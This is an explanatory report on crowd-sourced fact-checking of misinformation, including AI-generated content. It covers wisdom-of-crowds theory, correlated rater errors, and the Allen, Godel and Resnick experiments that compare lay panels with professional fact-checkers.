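# Crowd-sourced fact-checking of AI-generated misinformation: when lay crowds match or beat experts

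## What it means for a crowd to outperform experts

Crowd-sourced fact-checking combines the judgements of many ordinary people to decide whether a claim, article, image or video is false or misleading. The members of this crowd, or lay panel, have no training in fact-checking, and each judges separately. An aggregation rule, which can be as simple as an average or a majority vote, then combines their judgements into one. The traditional alternative is the professional fact-checker, a journalist or specialist paid to research claims and publish or record a verdict. The best-known crowd system in daily use is Community Notes, in which users of the social network X write and rate short corrections to other people's posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, later adopted it.

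Professional fact-checkers are few, and lately their number has been falling. The Duke Reporters' Lab keeps a worldwide list of fact-checking projects, and Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 still active on 1 June 2026. Ten had opened during 2025 and more than thirty had stopped posting. Many rely on money from social media companies, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in early 2025. Even in better years, fact-checkers had far more to check than they could handle. According to a 2021 article in Time, a 2020 report put the combined staff of Facebook's American fact-checking partners at 26, on a platform with more than 2 billion users and 8 billion distinct web links a year.

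AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but the available counts of it are all partial. By March 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms", sites that publish large amounts of machine-written material as news or information. That was more than double the number a year earlier, and the company reported growth of 300 to 500 sites a month. The figure comes from a product launch, and content farms don't necessarily publish falsehoods, so it is only a loose guide to AI-generated misinformation, meaning false or misleading text, images, audio or video that an AI model produced wholly or mainly. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that collects the output of fact-checking organisations, offers a closer measure. EDMO (2025) reported a record in November 2025, when 210 of 1,722 fact-checking articles (12%) dealt with AI content.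 EDMO (2026) reported a share of 15% in July 2026, but the number of such articles was again 210, out of a smaller total of 1,361. Both EDMO counts also depend on what fact-checkers had time to write about.

### The ox and the jury

The case for using crowds usually starts with a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that he could not use, and ranked the remaining 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) gave the median guess as 1,207 lb and the true weight as 1,198 lb. Using the worksheets, Wallis (2014) corrected these to 1,208 lb and 1,197 lb in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*. The mean guess was also 1,197 lb, exactly the true weight. The individual guesses were much worse, with about a quarter at or below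 1,162 lb and about a quarter at or above 1,236 lb.

Averaging works here because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors cancel. But Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that anyone who thinks the average is too low can raise it by exaggerating, whereas nobody can pull the median towards their own view by misreporting it. A single absurd guess, such as a million pounds, also has little effect on the median. In Plymouth, the median happened to be 11 lb less accurate than the average.

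One entrant guessed exactly 1,197 lb, so the crowd did not beat every person in it, though the story is often retold as if it did. Crowds rarely beat all their members; *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), an analysis of almost 10,000 forecasting exercises on economic indicators, found that this happened in under 2% of them. The advantage of a crowd is that nobody has to know beforehand who the best guesser will be. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) builds this into its definition, calling a crowd wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than the judgement of one member picked at random. This is a low bar, and the paper's reanalysis of a sports betting experiment found a crowd that met it despite biased members and mediocre accuracy. A lay panel can also meet it and still be much less accurate than a journalist.

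Fact-checking more often means answering a yes-or-no question than estimating a quantity. The classic result for yes-or-no questions dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved that if each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. With 25 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. With 101 such raters, the figure is about 98%. The effect reverses when each rater is right less than half the time. If each of the 25 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure further.

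### Where a bigger crowd stops helping

Independence does most of the work in that calculation, and real crowds don't have it. Suppose that each rater's score has variance s² (the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of how widely scores scatter), and that the errors of any two raters have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n raters then has variance

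s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, the second term, which is independent noise, shrinks towards zero, but the first term, s²r, stays the same. With s² set to 1, the variance of the average is as follows.

| Number of raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.301 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 raters to 1,000 cuts the variance by less than a fifth. The remaining variance comes from shared error, meaning mistakes that most members of a crowd make in the same direction. A bias that everyone shares equally, such as a whole population being slightly too trusting, doesn't appear in the formula, but it adds its square to the expected squared error whatever the size of the crowd.

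Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simple case above, that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which can never exceed 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, finds that twelve judges with similar training, whose biases correlate at 0.9, remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Their random noise, however, falls to 0.29 of one judge's, so the twelve will look steady and sure while being almost as biased as any one of them.

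Shared error also appears in measurements, not just in calculations like these. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models on items with known answers and found that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of those joint failures were the same mistake, a verdict of "contradiction" when the correct label was something else. The numbers don't carry over to people, but the same pattern is worth looking for in a human crowd.

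A secret ballot does not solve the problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry explains, voters who never speak to each other may still have seen the same misleading evidence. Suppose, as before, that each member of a crowd is right 60% of the time, and that none of them consult each other. On four items in five, the evidence is fair and each rater is right 70% of the time. The fifth item is a skilful fake that only 20% of raters see through. A majority of 25 is now right about 79% of the time instead of 85%, and no crowd of any size gets above 80%, because a larger crowd is more likely to be fooled by the fake. Dietrich and List prove more generally that if people only tend to be competent, and some situations mislead them, larger groups are still better than smaller ones but their reliability stops short of certainty.

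### What a crowd needs, and who can take it away

Three conditions follow from all this: independence, diversity and some knowledge in the crowd.

Crowd members' judgements stop being independent when people copy one another. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing other members' estimates made the estimates more alike and could make the crowd less accurate. The same holds when the other opinion comes from an AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements across 10 datasets, including one on deepfakes (synthetic or altered media that make a person appear to say or do something they did not) and one on news headlines. In the first, people saw an AI's advice before deciding. In the second, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person broke any tie. The separate judgements were more accurate in every dataset, by about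 4.5 percentage points overall. However, when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time, which suggests that cases hard enough to fool the AI often fool people too.

Diversity lowers r. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that the most useful person to add to a crowd is one whose judgements differ as much as possible from everyone else's, and that such a person can be worth adding even if they are somewhat less skilled. Statisticians deliberately create this kind of diversity in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, by letting each tree choose from only a few randomly selected variables at each step. The textbook chapter *Random Forests* justifies this with the variance formula above. Designers of fact-checking crowds seek similar diversity by balancing political parties or, in Community Notes,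 by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree, a rule known as bridging.

The competitors in the weight-guessing contest Galton studied included butchers and farmers, and some were expert judges of cattle. Averaging helps only when some of the crowd know something about the subject.

*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) urges caution about comparing fact-checking to guessing the weight of the ox at Plymouth, mainly because people design false stories to trick readers, whereas nobody was disguising the ox's weight. A deceiver can choose which items the crowd sees. If most people judge a photograph by whether the hands look natural, a generator that draws hands well fools all of those people at once, and their errors no longer cancel out. The deceiver is in effect searching for items that the average rater judges correctly less than half the time, where Condorcet's theorem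 predicts that adding raters makes the majority less accurate. AI makes this search easier, since a forger can make many versions and keep the one that works. The ox contest is therefore weak evidence of how often a crowd will catch a deliberate fake, which only experiments on such material can measure.

### Three meanings of "better than experts"

A claim that a crowd matched or beat fact-checkers may be about agreement, truth or usefulness, and a crowd can do well on one of these and badly on another.

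Studies of news stories usually measure agreement with fact-checkers, because most stories have no established correct answer to score against. Researchers have several fact-checkers rate the same articles, set one expert's ratings aside, and compare how closely the crowd's combined rating and the other experts' ratings match them. The person set aside is the held-out expert, and the score that the other experts reach is the expert benchmark. Sanderson and Tucker used a similar method, counting how often one fact-checker's verdict matched the most common verdict among the rest. The method is sensible, but it treats fact-checkers' judgments as the truth, so a crowd that avoids an error they all share gets a lower score. A crowd may also beat a single expert merely because its rating is an average and the expert's is not. The benchmark is also easier to reach where fact-checkers often disagree,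 which makes studies hard to compare.

The correct answer is known for some material. A researcher who generated half of a set of videos with an AI model, for example, knows which half and can score a crowd and a group of specialists against that fact. "Better" then means what most readers would expect. However, such a test measures only whether people can tell that AI made something, not whether they can tell that a post is misleading. EDMO attributed part of the rise in its 2026 figures to a fashion for AI-made "fan cams" during the men's football World Cup, while miscaptioned media, which are authentic pictures with a false account of what they show, would pass any test for AI origin.

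Usefulness concerns the effect of fact-checking on a live platform, including its coverage (the share of false or misleading posts that receive a visible correction), speed, reach and trust. If a platform has 10,000 false posts, professionals might examine 100 and correct 95, while a crowd examines 2,000 and corrects 1,400. The crowd is less accurate, at 70% against 95%, but it corrects nearly fifteen times as many posts. Whether that is a better result depends on how many true posts the crowd wrongly marked, how soon the corrections appeared, and whether readers believed them. Sanderson and Tucker suggest that a representative crowd might be harder to accuse of political bias than a professional partner. This argument about trust would hold even if the crowd were somewhat less accurate.

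### The measures

Correlation measures how closely the crowd's ratings and the experts' ratings rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If fact-checkers rate the accuracy of three articles 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale and the crowd rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the crowd's high and low ratings are less extreme. A high correlation between crowd and expert ratings is desirable, but a high correlation between individual raters' errors (r in the formula above) is not.

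The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen false item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC can reveal crowd knowledge that a majority vote misses. Suppose that 35% of raters call a typical false article false, while only 15% say the same of a typical true one. A majority vote would never flag anything, but a large crowd's percentages would still separate false articles from true ones well, and a platform that had checked those percentages against known cases could set its threshold at 25%. A platform can correct some shared errors this way, provided that their direction is known and doesn't change.

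A false positive is a true post that the crowd flags as false, and a false negative is a false post that it lets through. The relative number of each depends heavily on how rare false posts are. If 50 of 1,000 posts are false, and a crowd flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 true posts, it has caught 80% of the false posts and wrongly flagged only 10% of the true ones. Yet 95 of its 135 flags, or 70%, are mistakes. Overall accuracy hides this, because the crowd is right on 895 posts, while a rule that flagged nothing would be right on 950.

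## Two 2021 experiments on rating news that disagreed

In the winter of 2019–20, two American research teams began asking ordinary people and professional fact-checkers to judge the same news stories. They published their results in September and October 2021. One team reported that a panel of about ten lay people, who had read only the headline and opening sentence, agreed with fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The other team reported that none of the crowds it assembled performed as well as a single professional.

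### Stories that Facebook had flagged

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, wanted to test crowds on the material that a platform would send to fact-checkers. In most earlier experiments the researchers had picked the statements themselves, and their choice strongly affects how well a crowd does, since almost anyone can reject the claim that the earth is a cube but few people know how deep the Pacific is. The team therefore obtained 796 links from Facebook, selected by an automated process that favoured stories that were about civic or health topics, that Facebook's models rated as likely to be false (because of sceptical comments, for instance), or that were spreading widely.

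Four research assistants then identified 299 articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence. The team dropped these and 34 dead links, then drew 207 articles at random from the remaining 463. Facebook's software had labelled 109 of the 207 as political. Dropping the 299 made sense in an experiment about headlines, but it removed more than a third of the articles Facebook had supplied. A platform that copied the method would need another way to handle such articles, which can still mislead through implication or through claims further down.

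The lay raters were 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judged 20 articles chosen at random, and each article received about 100 ratings. Half of the raters also saw the publisher's web address. All of them answered seven questions about each article on a seven-point scale, such as whether it was accurate, whether it was unbiased and whether it described something that really happened, and the team averaged the answers into one score. Raters also chose a verdict of true, misleading, false or not sure. They spent an average of 36 seconds on each article, which left little time to look anything up.

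Everyone received the same flat fee, with no bonus for agreeing with the fact-checkers. A bonus might have encouraged more careful work, but critics could have accused the team of paying people to copy the fact-checkers' bias. Distrust of fact-checkers was one reason for testing crowds. Allen and colleagues cite a 2019 Poynter report that 70% of Republicans, and half of Americans overall, thought fact-checkers were biased.

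For the comparison, the team hired three freelance fact-checkers with more than 2,000 hours of logged experience between them. They read each article in full and spent up to half an hour researching its main claim online. After the first 20 articles, they discussed their disagreements with the researchers, who concluded that these came from reasoned judgement rather than carelessness. The fact-checkers then rated the rest without consulting each other.

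The three freelancers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62. All three gave the same verdict on 49% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42%, and each gave a different verdict on the remaining 9%. They agreed less on political stories (0.56) than on others (0.69). Other professionals have shown similar levels of agreement. Four professional journalists who later rated the same articles had an average correlation of 0.67, and an earlier comparison of two fact-checking organisations, FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, found a correlation of 0.66.

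To see how many lay raters it would take to reach 0.62, the team simulated crowds from the ratings collected. For each article, they drew equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans at random, averaged their scores, and compared the result with the average score of the three fact-checkers. They repeated this 1,000 times for each crowd size from 2 to 26.

A crowd of 8 who saw the publisher reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers, and a crowd of 12 who didn't see it reached 0.57. The team treated both as matching the benchmark of 0.62, the correlation between individual fact-checkers, because the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. That is weaker evidence than showing that the correlations were equal. Crowds of 22 who saw the publisher reached 0.66, significantly above the benchmark. However, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Searching For or Reviewing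 Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* that the comparison favors the crowd, because the team scored crowds against the average of three fact-checkers but scored each fact-checker against only one other.

The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about equally well on political and non-political stories. The fact-checkers agreed less with each other about politics, so the crowd looked strongest there when compared with them. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a paper on Community Notes, cites the experiment as evidence that a small, politically balanced crowd can match professionals on contested political news. This is a fair description of the comparison, but the crowd came out ahead on politics because the fact-checkers disagreed more, not because lay raters were especially good at judging political stories.

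A platform also needs to decide whether a particular story is true, so the team tested how well the crowd's scores separated articles that most of the fact-checkers called true from the rest. The rest included false articles, misleading ones, and ones the fact-checkers could not settle. With 26 raters, the area under the curve was 0.86 when the publisher was shown and 0.83 when it was not. Larger crowds added little in either case.

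The crowd did much better on articles where all three fact-checkers agreed. The area under the curve was between 0.90 and 0.92 on those 102 articles, but between 0.74 and 0.78 on the 105 where they disagreed. The team also turned the scores into verdicts of true or not true by finding the best cut-off on 80% of the articles and applying it to the other 20%. These verdicts were right for about 83% of unanimous articles and 74% of contested ones. The best cut-off was slightly above the middle of the scale, so a platform would do better to treat articles with middling scores as not true.

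It is unclear how much the crowd is to blame for the weaker result on contested articles. When two fact-checkers outvote a third, the "correct" answer is uncertain, and no crowd could predict it perfectly. But a platform cannot tell beforehand which stories will divide fact-checkers, and half the stories in this sample did.

### Party, knowledge and reflection

The raters also answered questions about their party preference and political knowledge, and took the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people stop to check an answer that comes to mind easily. In a well-known item, a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

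Allen and colleagues found that people who scored higher on the reflection test agreed more with the fact-checkers, as did people who knew more about politics. Both patterns held among Democrats and among Republicans. Psychologists debate whether clever partisans mostly use their reasoning to defend their own side. These results count against that idea, because if they did, better reasoners from the two parties would disagree more with each other.

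Democrats also agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. This is harder to interpret, because the study measured agreement with fact-checkers, not truth. If the three freelance fact-checkers leaned left, Democrats would match them better without being more accurate. The gap also appeared on non-political stories, which counts somewhat against that explanation, although many subjects that seem non-political have a political side. The team advised caution because their raters were not nationally representative.

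With 26 raters, a crowd of only Democrats, only people who scored high on reflection, or only the politically knowledgeable was not significantly closer to the fact-checkers than an ordinary balanced crowd. The weaker raters' errors were largely random, so they averaged out with enough people. Selecting better raters did roughly halve the number needed to reach the benchmark. A platform can therefore pay for more raters or screen for better ones, but an all-Democrat panel would give up the political balance meant to make the crowd hard to accuse of bias, for almost no gain in accuracy.

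Ratings were cheap, at about $0.90 for ten, based on $0.15 a minute and 36 seconds a rating. The team itself spent about $1.13 for every ten ratings, because it paid $2.25 for 20 articles and the accompanying questionnaires. Even at $0.90 a link, having crowds rate a million links a day would cost a platform about $330 million a year. Crowds would still need software to choose what they look at, as Facebook's software did here.

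Allen and colleagues suggested that platforms show doubtful articles to fewer people, in proportion to the crowd's score. This avoids a hard line between true and false and limits the damage when the crowd is somewhat wrong. They did not propose replacing fact-checkers, and they stressed that individual raters often misjudged headlines even where the crowd did well.

They also acknowledged that they depended on Facebook for the links and didn't know exactly how it had chosen them. They considered whether the company had given them an unusually easy set to make crowdsourcing look good. As a partial check, they ran the same analysis on headlines that researchers had picked for an earlier study. The crowd did substantially better on those, so Facebook's articles were at least harder than typical laboratory material. MIT News' *Study*, the university's announcement of the results, discloses that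 Allen was a former Facebook employee who still had a financial interest in the company.

### Popular stories in their first three days

The second experiment, *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), tested whether crowds could judge a story while it was still spreading. The team collected judgements on 135 popular articles, all within 72 hours of publication. They chose the articles by a fixed rule so that nobody on the team could favour easy or difficult ones. They used three lists of low-quality news sites that earlier research had identified as sources of false stories. One list leaned left, one leaned right and one had no clear leaning. Each day the team sent out the most popular article from each list over the previous 24 hours, according to a news aggregator.

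About 90 American adults, recruited through a survey firm, and six professional fact-checkers evaluated each article. Lay raters received the full article, not just the headline, and the team gathered 12,883 evaluations in total. Fact-checking organisations were unlikely to have examined stories this new, so the team treated the most common verdict among its own fact-checkers as correct. Not every article from a dubious site is false, and CSMaP's *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?* explains that the selection rule was meant to balance true and false stories as well as political leanings.

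The team built hundreds of simulated crowds of up to 25 people from the lay ratings and compared them with the expert benchmark, which was how often one fact-checker agreed with most of the others. They combined the ratings either with simple rules, such as taking the most common answer, or with machine-learning models that used the crowd's answers as inputs. Sanderson and Tucker, two of the paper's seven authors, gave the main results in their commentary.

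| Crowd | How the team combined ratings | Agreement with fact-checkers | Expert benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or politically balanced | Simple rules | Below 63% | 72.8% |
| High political knowledge only | Simple rules | 64% | 72.8% |
| 25 ordinary people | Best machine-learning model | 68% | 69.4% |
| 10 people with high political knowledge | Best machine-learning model | 68% | 69.4% |

The benchmark is lower in the last two rows because it was 69.4% on the articles used for the machine-learning results. Most of the models did no better than the simple rules, and only the two in the table came near the professionals. The 68% is a little less impressive than it looks, since the best result from many attempts is usually partly due to luck. But it is only 1.4 percentage points below the benchmark, or about two articles out of 135.

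If 25 independent raters were each right 60% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 85% of the time. Godel and colleagues' crowds never reached 65% with simple rules, so either the individual raters were barely better than chance or they were making the same mistakes. Related work by the same group suggests they were making the same mistakes. In *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Godel and colleagues found that individuals who read a full article within two days of publication matched the fact-checkers' verdict nearly 60% of the time. Their articles included mainstream news, so the figure probably overstates how well people do on low-quality sites alone. But if it is roughly right, adding more raters improved accuracy very little.

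Political knowledge had a similar effect in both experiments. In the table, 10 knowledgeable raters do as well as 25 ordinary ones, and Allen and colleagues found that selecting better raters roughly halved the crowd they needed. They concluded that selection was optional, because a large enough ordinary crowd did as well. Godel and colleagues took this as a warning to platforms that planned to rely on a representative sample of their users, because their crowds did best when they excluded most of the population.

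They concluded that crowds provide some real information about the quality of news but cannot perform as well as professionals. Godel told CSMaP that the idea was appealing but that "it wasn't effective in our experiment". Sanderson and Tucker added that the true gap might be wider, because the fact-checkers had only searched the internet and had not telephoned sources or done the other slow work that goes into a published fact-check. The same was true of the freelancers in the other experiment, so both studies compared the crowd with professionals doing fairly quick online checks.

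### Three differences in design

The two teams collected different articles, at different times, and showed their raters different amounts of each story. Sanderson and Tucker named these three differences as possible reasons for the conflicting results and noted that there were many others.

They thought that the choice of articles could explain much of the gap. Facebook's links came from a mixture of outlets. Of the 207 articles, 46 came from sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high or very high for factual reporting, and only 23 came from sites in its lowest categories. All of Godel and colleagues' articles came from sites with a record of false stories. Sanderson and Tucker reported preliminary, unpublished results showing that ordinary people judge mainstream news much better than news from low-quality sites. This would make sense if raters rely partly on the general look of a story.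 A crowd that can tell a respectable newspaper from a conspiracy site will score well on a mixed set of articles, but badly when every story comes from a dubious source.

If that is what happened, the raters weren't relying mainly on the publisher's name. Allen and colleagues hid the name from half of their raters, and the correlation between crowd and fact-checker ratings fell by only 0.03 to 0.06. Any clue to quality must have come mostly from the headlines and opening sentences, such as an excited tone or an implausible claim. Such clues are also the easiest for a language model to remove, since it can write an invented story in the sober style of a news agency. Both teams gathered their articles before AI-written news became common, and neither tested how crowds cope with AI-generated misinformation.

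The second difference is timing. Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old when people rated them, so their truth was often well established. Some raters might have remembered hearing that a story had turned out to be false, and the fact-checkers could find corrections that others had already published. Godel and colleagues' raters and fact-checkers worked before most of that help existed. Neither experiment compared ratings of the same articles early and late, so it is unclear whether freshness hurts crowds more than professionals. Platforms most need accurate ratings in the first few days, when most people see a story. Godel and colleagues' design is closer to the real task in this respect, while Allen and colleagues' mixture of outlets is closer to what a platform would have to sort through.

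The third difference is that Godel and colleagues' crowds saw whole articles rather than headlines, which should have helped them. Aslett and colleagues tested this by giving some people the full text of a new article and others only the headline and opening sentence. The full text raised the chance of a correct judgement by about 9 percentage points when the source was hidden and about 6 when it was shown. Godel and colleagues' crowds did worse despite this advantage, so the other differences must account for more than the whole gap. The advantage may have been smaller here, though, because Allen and colleagues had removed every article without a factual claim near the top, leaving the ones for which a headline was most likely to be enough.

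The way the teams turned ratings into verdicts could also have contributed. Allen and colleagues asked seven questions with seven possible answers each, and used the data to decide where to put the line between true and not true. Taking the most common answer discards information about how confident people are and assumes that the right threshold is already known. When Allen and colleagues used their raters' simple verdicts instead of the detailed scores, their results became somewhat weaker. The better machine-learning models in Godel and colleagues' study may have recovered part of this information, which would fit the rise from about 63% to 68%.

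### The case for crowds

Two years later, Cameron Martel and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (2023). They reported that crowd ratings correlate strongly with fact-checkers' ratings, both for individual stories and for the quality of whole news outlets, across studies with different designs, materials and participants. According to *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, an Association for Psychological Science article on the review, a crowd of about 20 is enough for this. Three of the review's four authors, Allen, Pennycook and Rand, had also written the 2021 paper with the positive result, so the review is not an independent judgment on the dispute. A strong correlation is also compatible with the findings of Godel and colleagues, who agreed that crowds provide useful information and disputed only whether it was enough to match a professional.

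Much of the review's argument depends on partisan errors cancelling out in a balanced crowd, since Democrats and Republicans are both more likely to flag content from the other side. Suppose a story deserves a score of 4, and Democrats rate it 2 points too low on average while Republicans rate it 2 points too high. A balanced crowd then averages 4, the correct score. If Democrats are instead 1 point too low and Republicans 3 points too high, the crowd averages 5. The errors cancel fully only when they are the same size, and Allen and colleagues' own data showed that the two parties differed in how far they agreed with fact-checkers.

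It also depends on having two sides of similar size. Allen and colleagues pointed out that this is roughly true of American parties but not of every social division, and that a simple average could let a majority certify falsehoods about a minority. Martel and colleagues also warned of a "tyranny of the majority", and of political groups organising to mark down content they dislike.

Both 2021 experiments avoided the second danger by assigning articles to paid raters. Allen told MIT News that her team had not tested a system that anyone could join, and that platforms shouldn't expect equally good results from one. Her co-author David Rand worried less about zealots than about too few people taking part, because everyone benefits when somebody identifies a false story but few people have a reason to spend time doing it. Martel and colleagues saw partisanship as a partial answer, since people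 are motivated to check posts they dislike, though they also tend to rate posts that are already getting attention.

This doesn't settle why the two experiments disagreed, because they differed in too many ways at once. Meanwhile, Resnick and colleagues had asked a single pool of raters to judge most of the articles from both experiments, and had some of the raters search for evidence before deciding.

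## Lay panels that searched for evidence

Resnick and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of Michigan in March 2020, using 368 articles. These came from Allen and colleagues' set of links from Facebook and a fuller version of Godel and colleagues' set, which included the popular mainstream stories that Godel's team left out of its published results.

The team randomly assigned American workers on Mechanical Turk to one of three versions of the task. Some skimmed an article for about a minute and scored it from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). Others also spent up to five minutes using a search engine to look for evidence on both sides, then pasted in their search terms and the most convincing link. The rest did not search, but looked through up to four links per article that the searchers had found: the most popular among liberals, among moderates,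 among conservatives and overall.

Every article received 54 ratings in each version, 18 each from liberals, moderates and conservatives. The team accepted only workers who passed a quiz on the instructions and answered at least two of four questions about politics, so the raters were not quite ordinary people. Four experienced journalists also rated the articles, each after searching for evidence.

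In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), Roitero, Soprano and colleagues asked crowd workers to search for evidence before judging 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Workers agreed poorly with each other, but their combined ratings matched the experts' verdicts well. Because every worker searched, the experiment could not show how much searching helped.

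### How many lay raters equal a journalist

Resnick and colleagues set aside one journalist's ratings and measured how closely a lay panel's average score matched them across all the articles. They did the same for one, two or three of the remaining journalists, then repeated the process with each journalist's ratings set aside in turn. The average correlation with the held-out ratings was 0.65 for a single journalist, 0.70 for the average of two and 0.73 for the average of three. This method compared lay panels and journalists against the same ratings, which Allen and colleagues' main comparison did not do.

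The team then drew lay panels of different sizes from the 54 ratings and found the size at which each kind of panel did as well as the journalists. These sizes are averages, so a panel of 7.7 raters has eight raters on most articles and seven on the rest.

| To match | No research | Own search | Links found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One journalist | 7.7 raters | 3.4 raters | 3.8 raters |
| Two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 raters | 13.6 raters |
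| Three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 raters | More than 54 |

Only the panels that did their own searching matched three journalists. The study estimated that this took 15 raters, but that number is uncertain. When the team repeated the analysis on 500 random resamples of the articles, the number needed ranged from about 8 to 53. A panel of 18 searchers beat three journalists in about two-thirds of the resamples, and all 54 did so in 97%. The evidence that searchers beat one or two journalists is much stronger, since seven searchers beat one journalist in every resample and 18 beat two.

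Raters earned $0.50 an article without research and $1 with it. By the table's figures, matching one journalist costs about $4 either way, with eight raters who only read the article or four who search. Searching is worth paying for mainly when a platform wants something better than one journalist. Sixteen searchers cost $16 an article, while ten of Allen and colleagues' headline ratings cost about $1. Resnick and colleagues thought a platform probably could not sustain paying around $4 each to review even a tiny fraction of its posts. They preferred to use such panels as citizen juries to hear appeals and check how well a platform's other systems were working.

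### Why searching separately beat sharing links

A single rater's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with a journalist's, whether the rater had searched for evidence or read other people's links. But in panels of five or more, raters who had searched separately did better in at least 95% of the resamples.

Resnick and colleagues explain this with a simple model:

judgement = truth + group offset + rater noise.

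The truth is the score an article deserves. The group offset, or shared error, is the gap between that score and the average score a whole population of raters would give. Rater noise is everything that makes one person differ from the rest of the group, such as tiredness or an unlucky search. Averaging reduces the noise but not the offset. Two searchers picked at random had a correlation of only 0.47, but the averages of two groups of 18 had a correlation of 0.94. At that size almost all the remaining error is the offset, so adding more raters would do little to improve accuracy.

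The study's figures are enough to estimate how good each kind of panel could ever become. If one rater's scores have a correlation of c with a journalist's, and any two raters' scores have a correlation of a with each other, then the average of n raters has a correlation with the journalist of about

c × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)a)).

As n grows, this approaches c/√a. That limit is about 0.71 for raters who did no research (c = 0.46, a = 0.42), 0.77 for raters who searched separately (c = 0.52, a = 0.46), and 0.73 for raters who read shared links (c = 0.52, a = 0.51). Three journalists reached 0.73, which explains why even 54 raters with shared links fell short of them. Raters who read the same links agreed more with each other than separate searchers did, but no more with the journalists, so the extra agreement was partly agreement on the same mistakes.

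Any two journalists had a correlation of 0.65, so the formula gives journalists a ceiling of about 0.81. A large enough panel of journalists would therefore outperform any of these crowds.

A similar pattern appears among forecasters. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) studied 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams and found that pairs from the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong about the same question 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, so this is only an association, but it suggests that sharing information aligns people's mistakes more than sharing a method does.

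### Less partisan, but no closer on politics

Searching for evidence and reading shared links both brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together. The correlation between the two sides' average scores was 0.82 without research, 0.88 after searching and 0.90 after reading shared links. The effect was largest on the political stories from Facebook, where searching raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.81. The correlation hardly changed on Godel and colleagues' articles.

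Agreement between liberals and conservatives does not show that either group is right. Among participants who searched for evidence, matching one journalist took about two liberals or between five and six conservatives, and even 18 conservatives could not match two journalists. The conservatives may have judged less accurately, or the liberals and journalists may have shared a bias. Resnick and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations because neither the truth nor a group's shared bias can be observed directly.

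Searching helped least on political stories. On the 109 political articles from Facebook, matching one journalist took 5.8 raters without research and 5.2 with it. Matching two journalists took about 15 raters in both cases, and no panel matched three. Searching made raters from the two parties agree more, but it didn't bring the panel much closer to the journalists. The sample is small and the margins of error are wide, but platforms face their hardest disputes over political content, so these results weaken the general claim that a crowd that searches for evidence can replace a group of professionals.

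The searchers may also have been more diligent to begin with, so some of their advantage may not have come from searching. Their task was more demanding, and only 28% of the people who received it passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who did no research. Another reason for caution is that Facebook funded the study, and Resnick was a paid consultant to the company until May 2020.

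### Reconciling the two 2021 experiments

Because they used the same articles, Resnick and colleagues could test some explanations for the earlier conflict. Allen and colleagues' main comparison had given the crowd an easier target than the fact-checkers. In an appendix, they also scored both against single fact-checkers, and on these equal terms the crowd did slightly worse than a fact-checker. That result is closer to what Godel and colleagues found.

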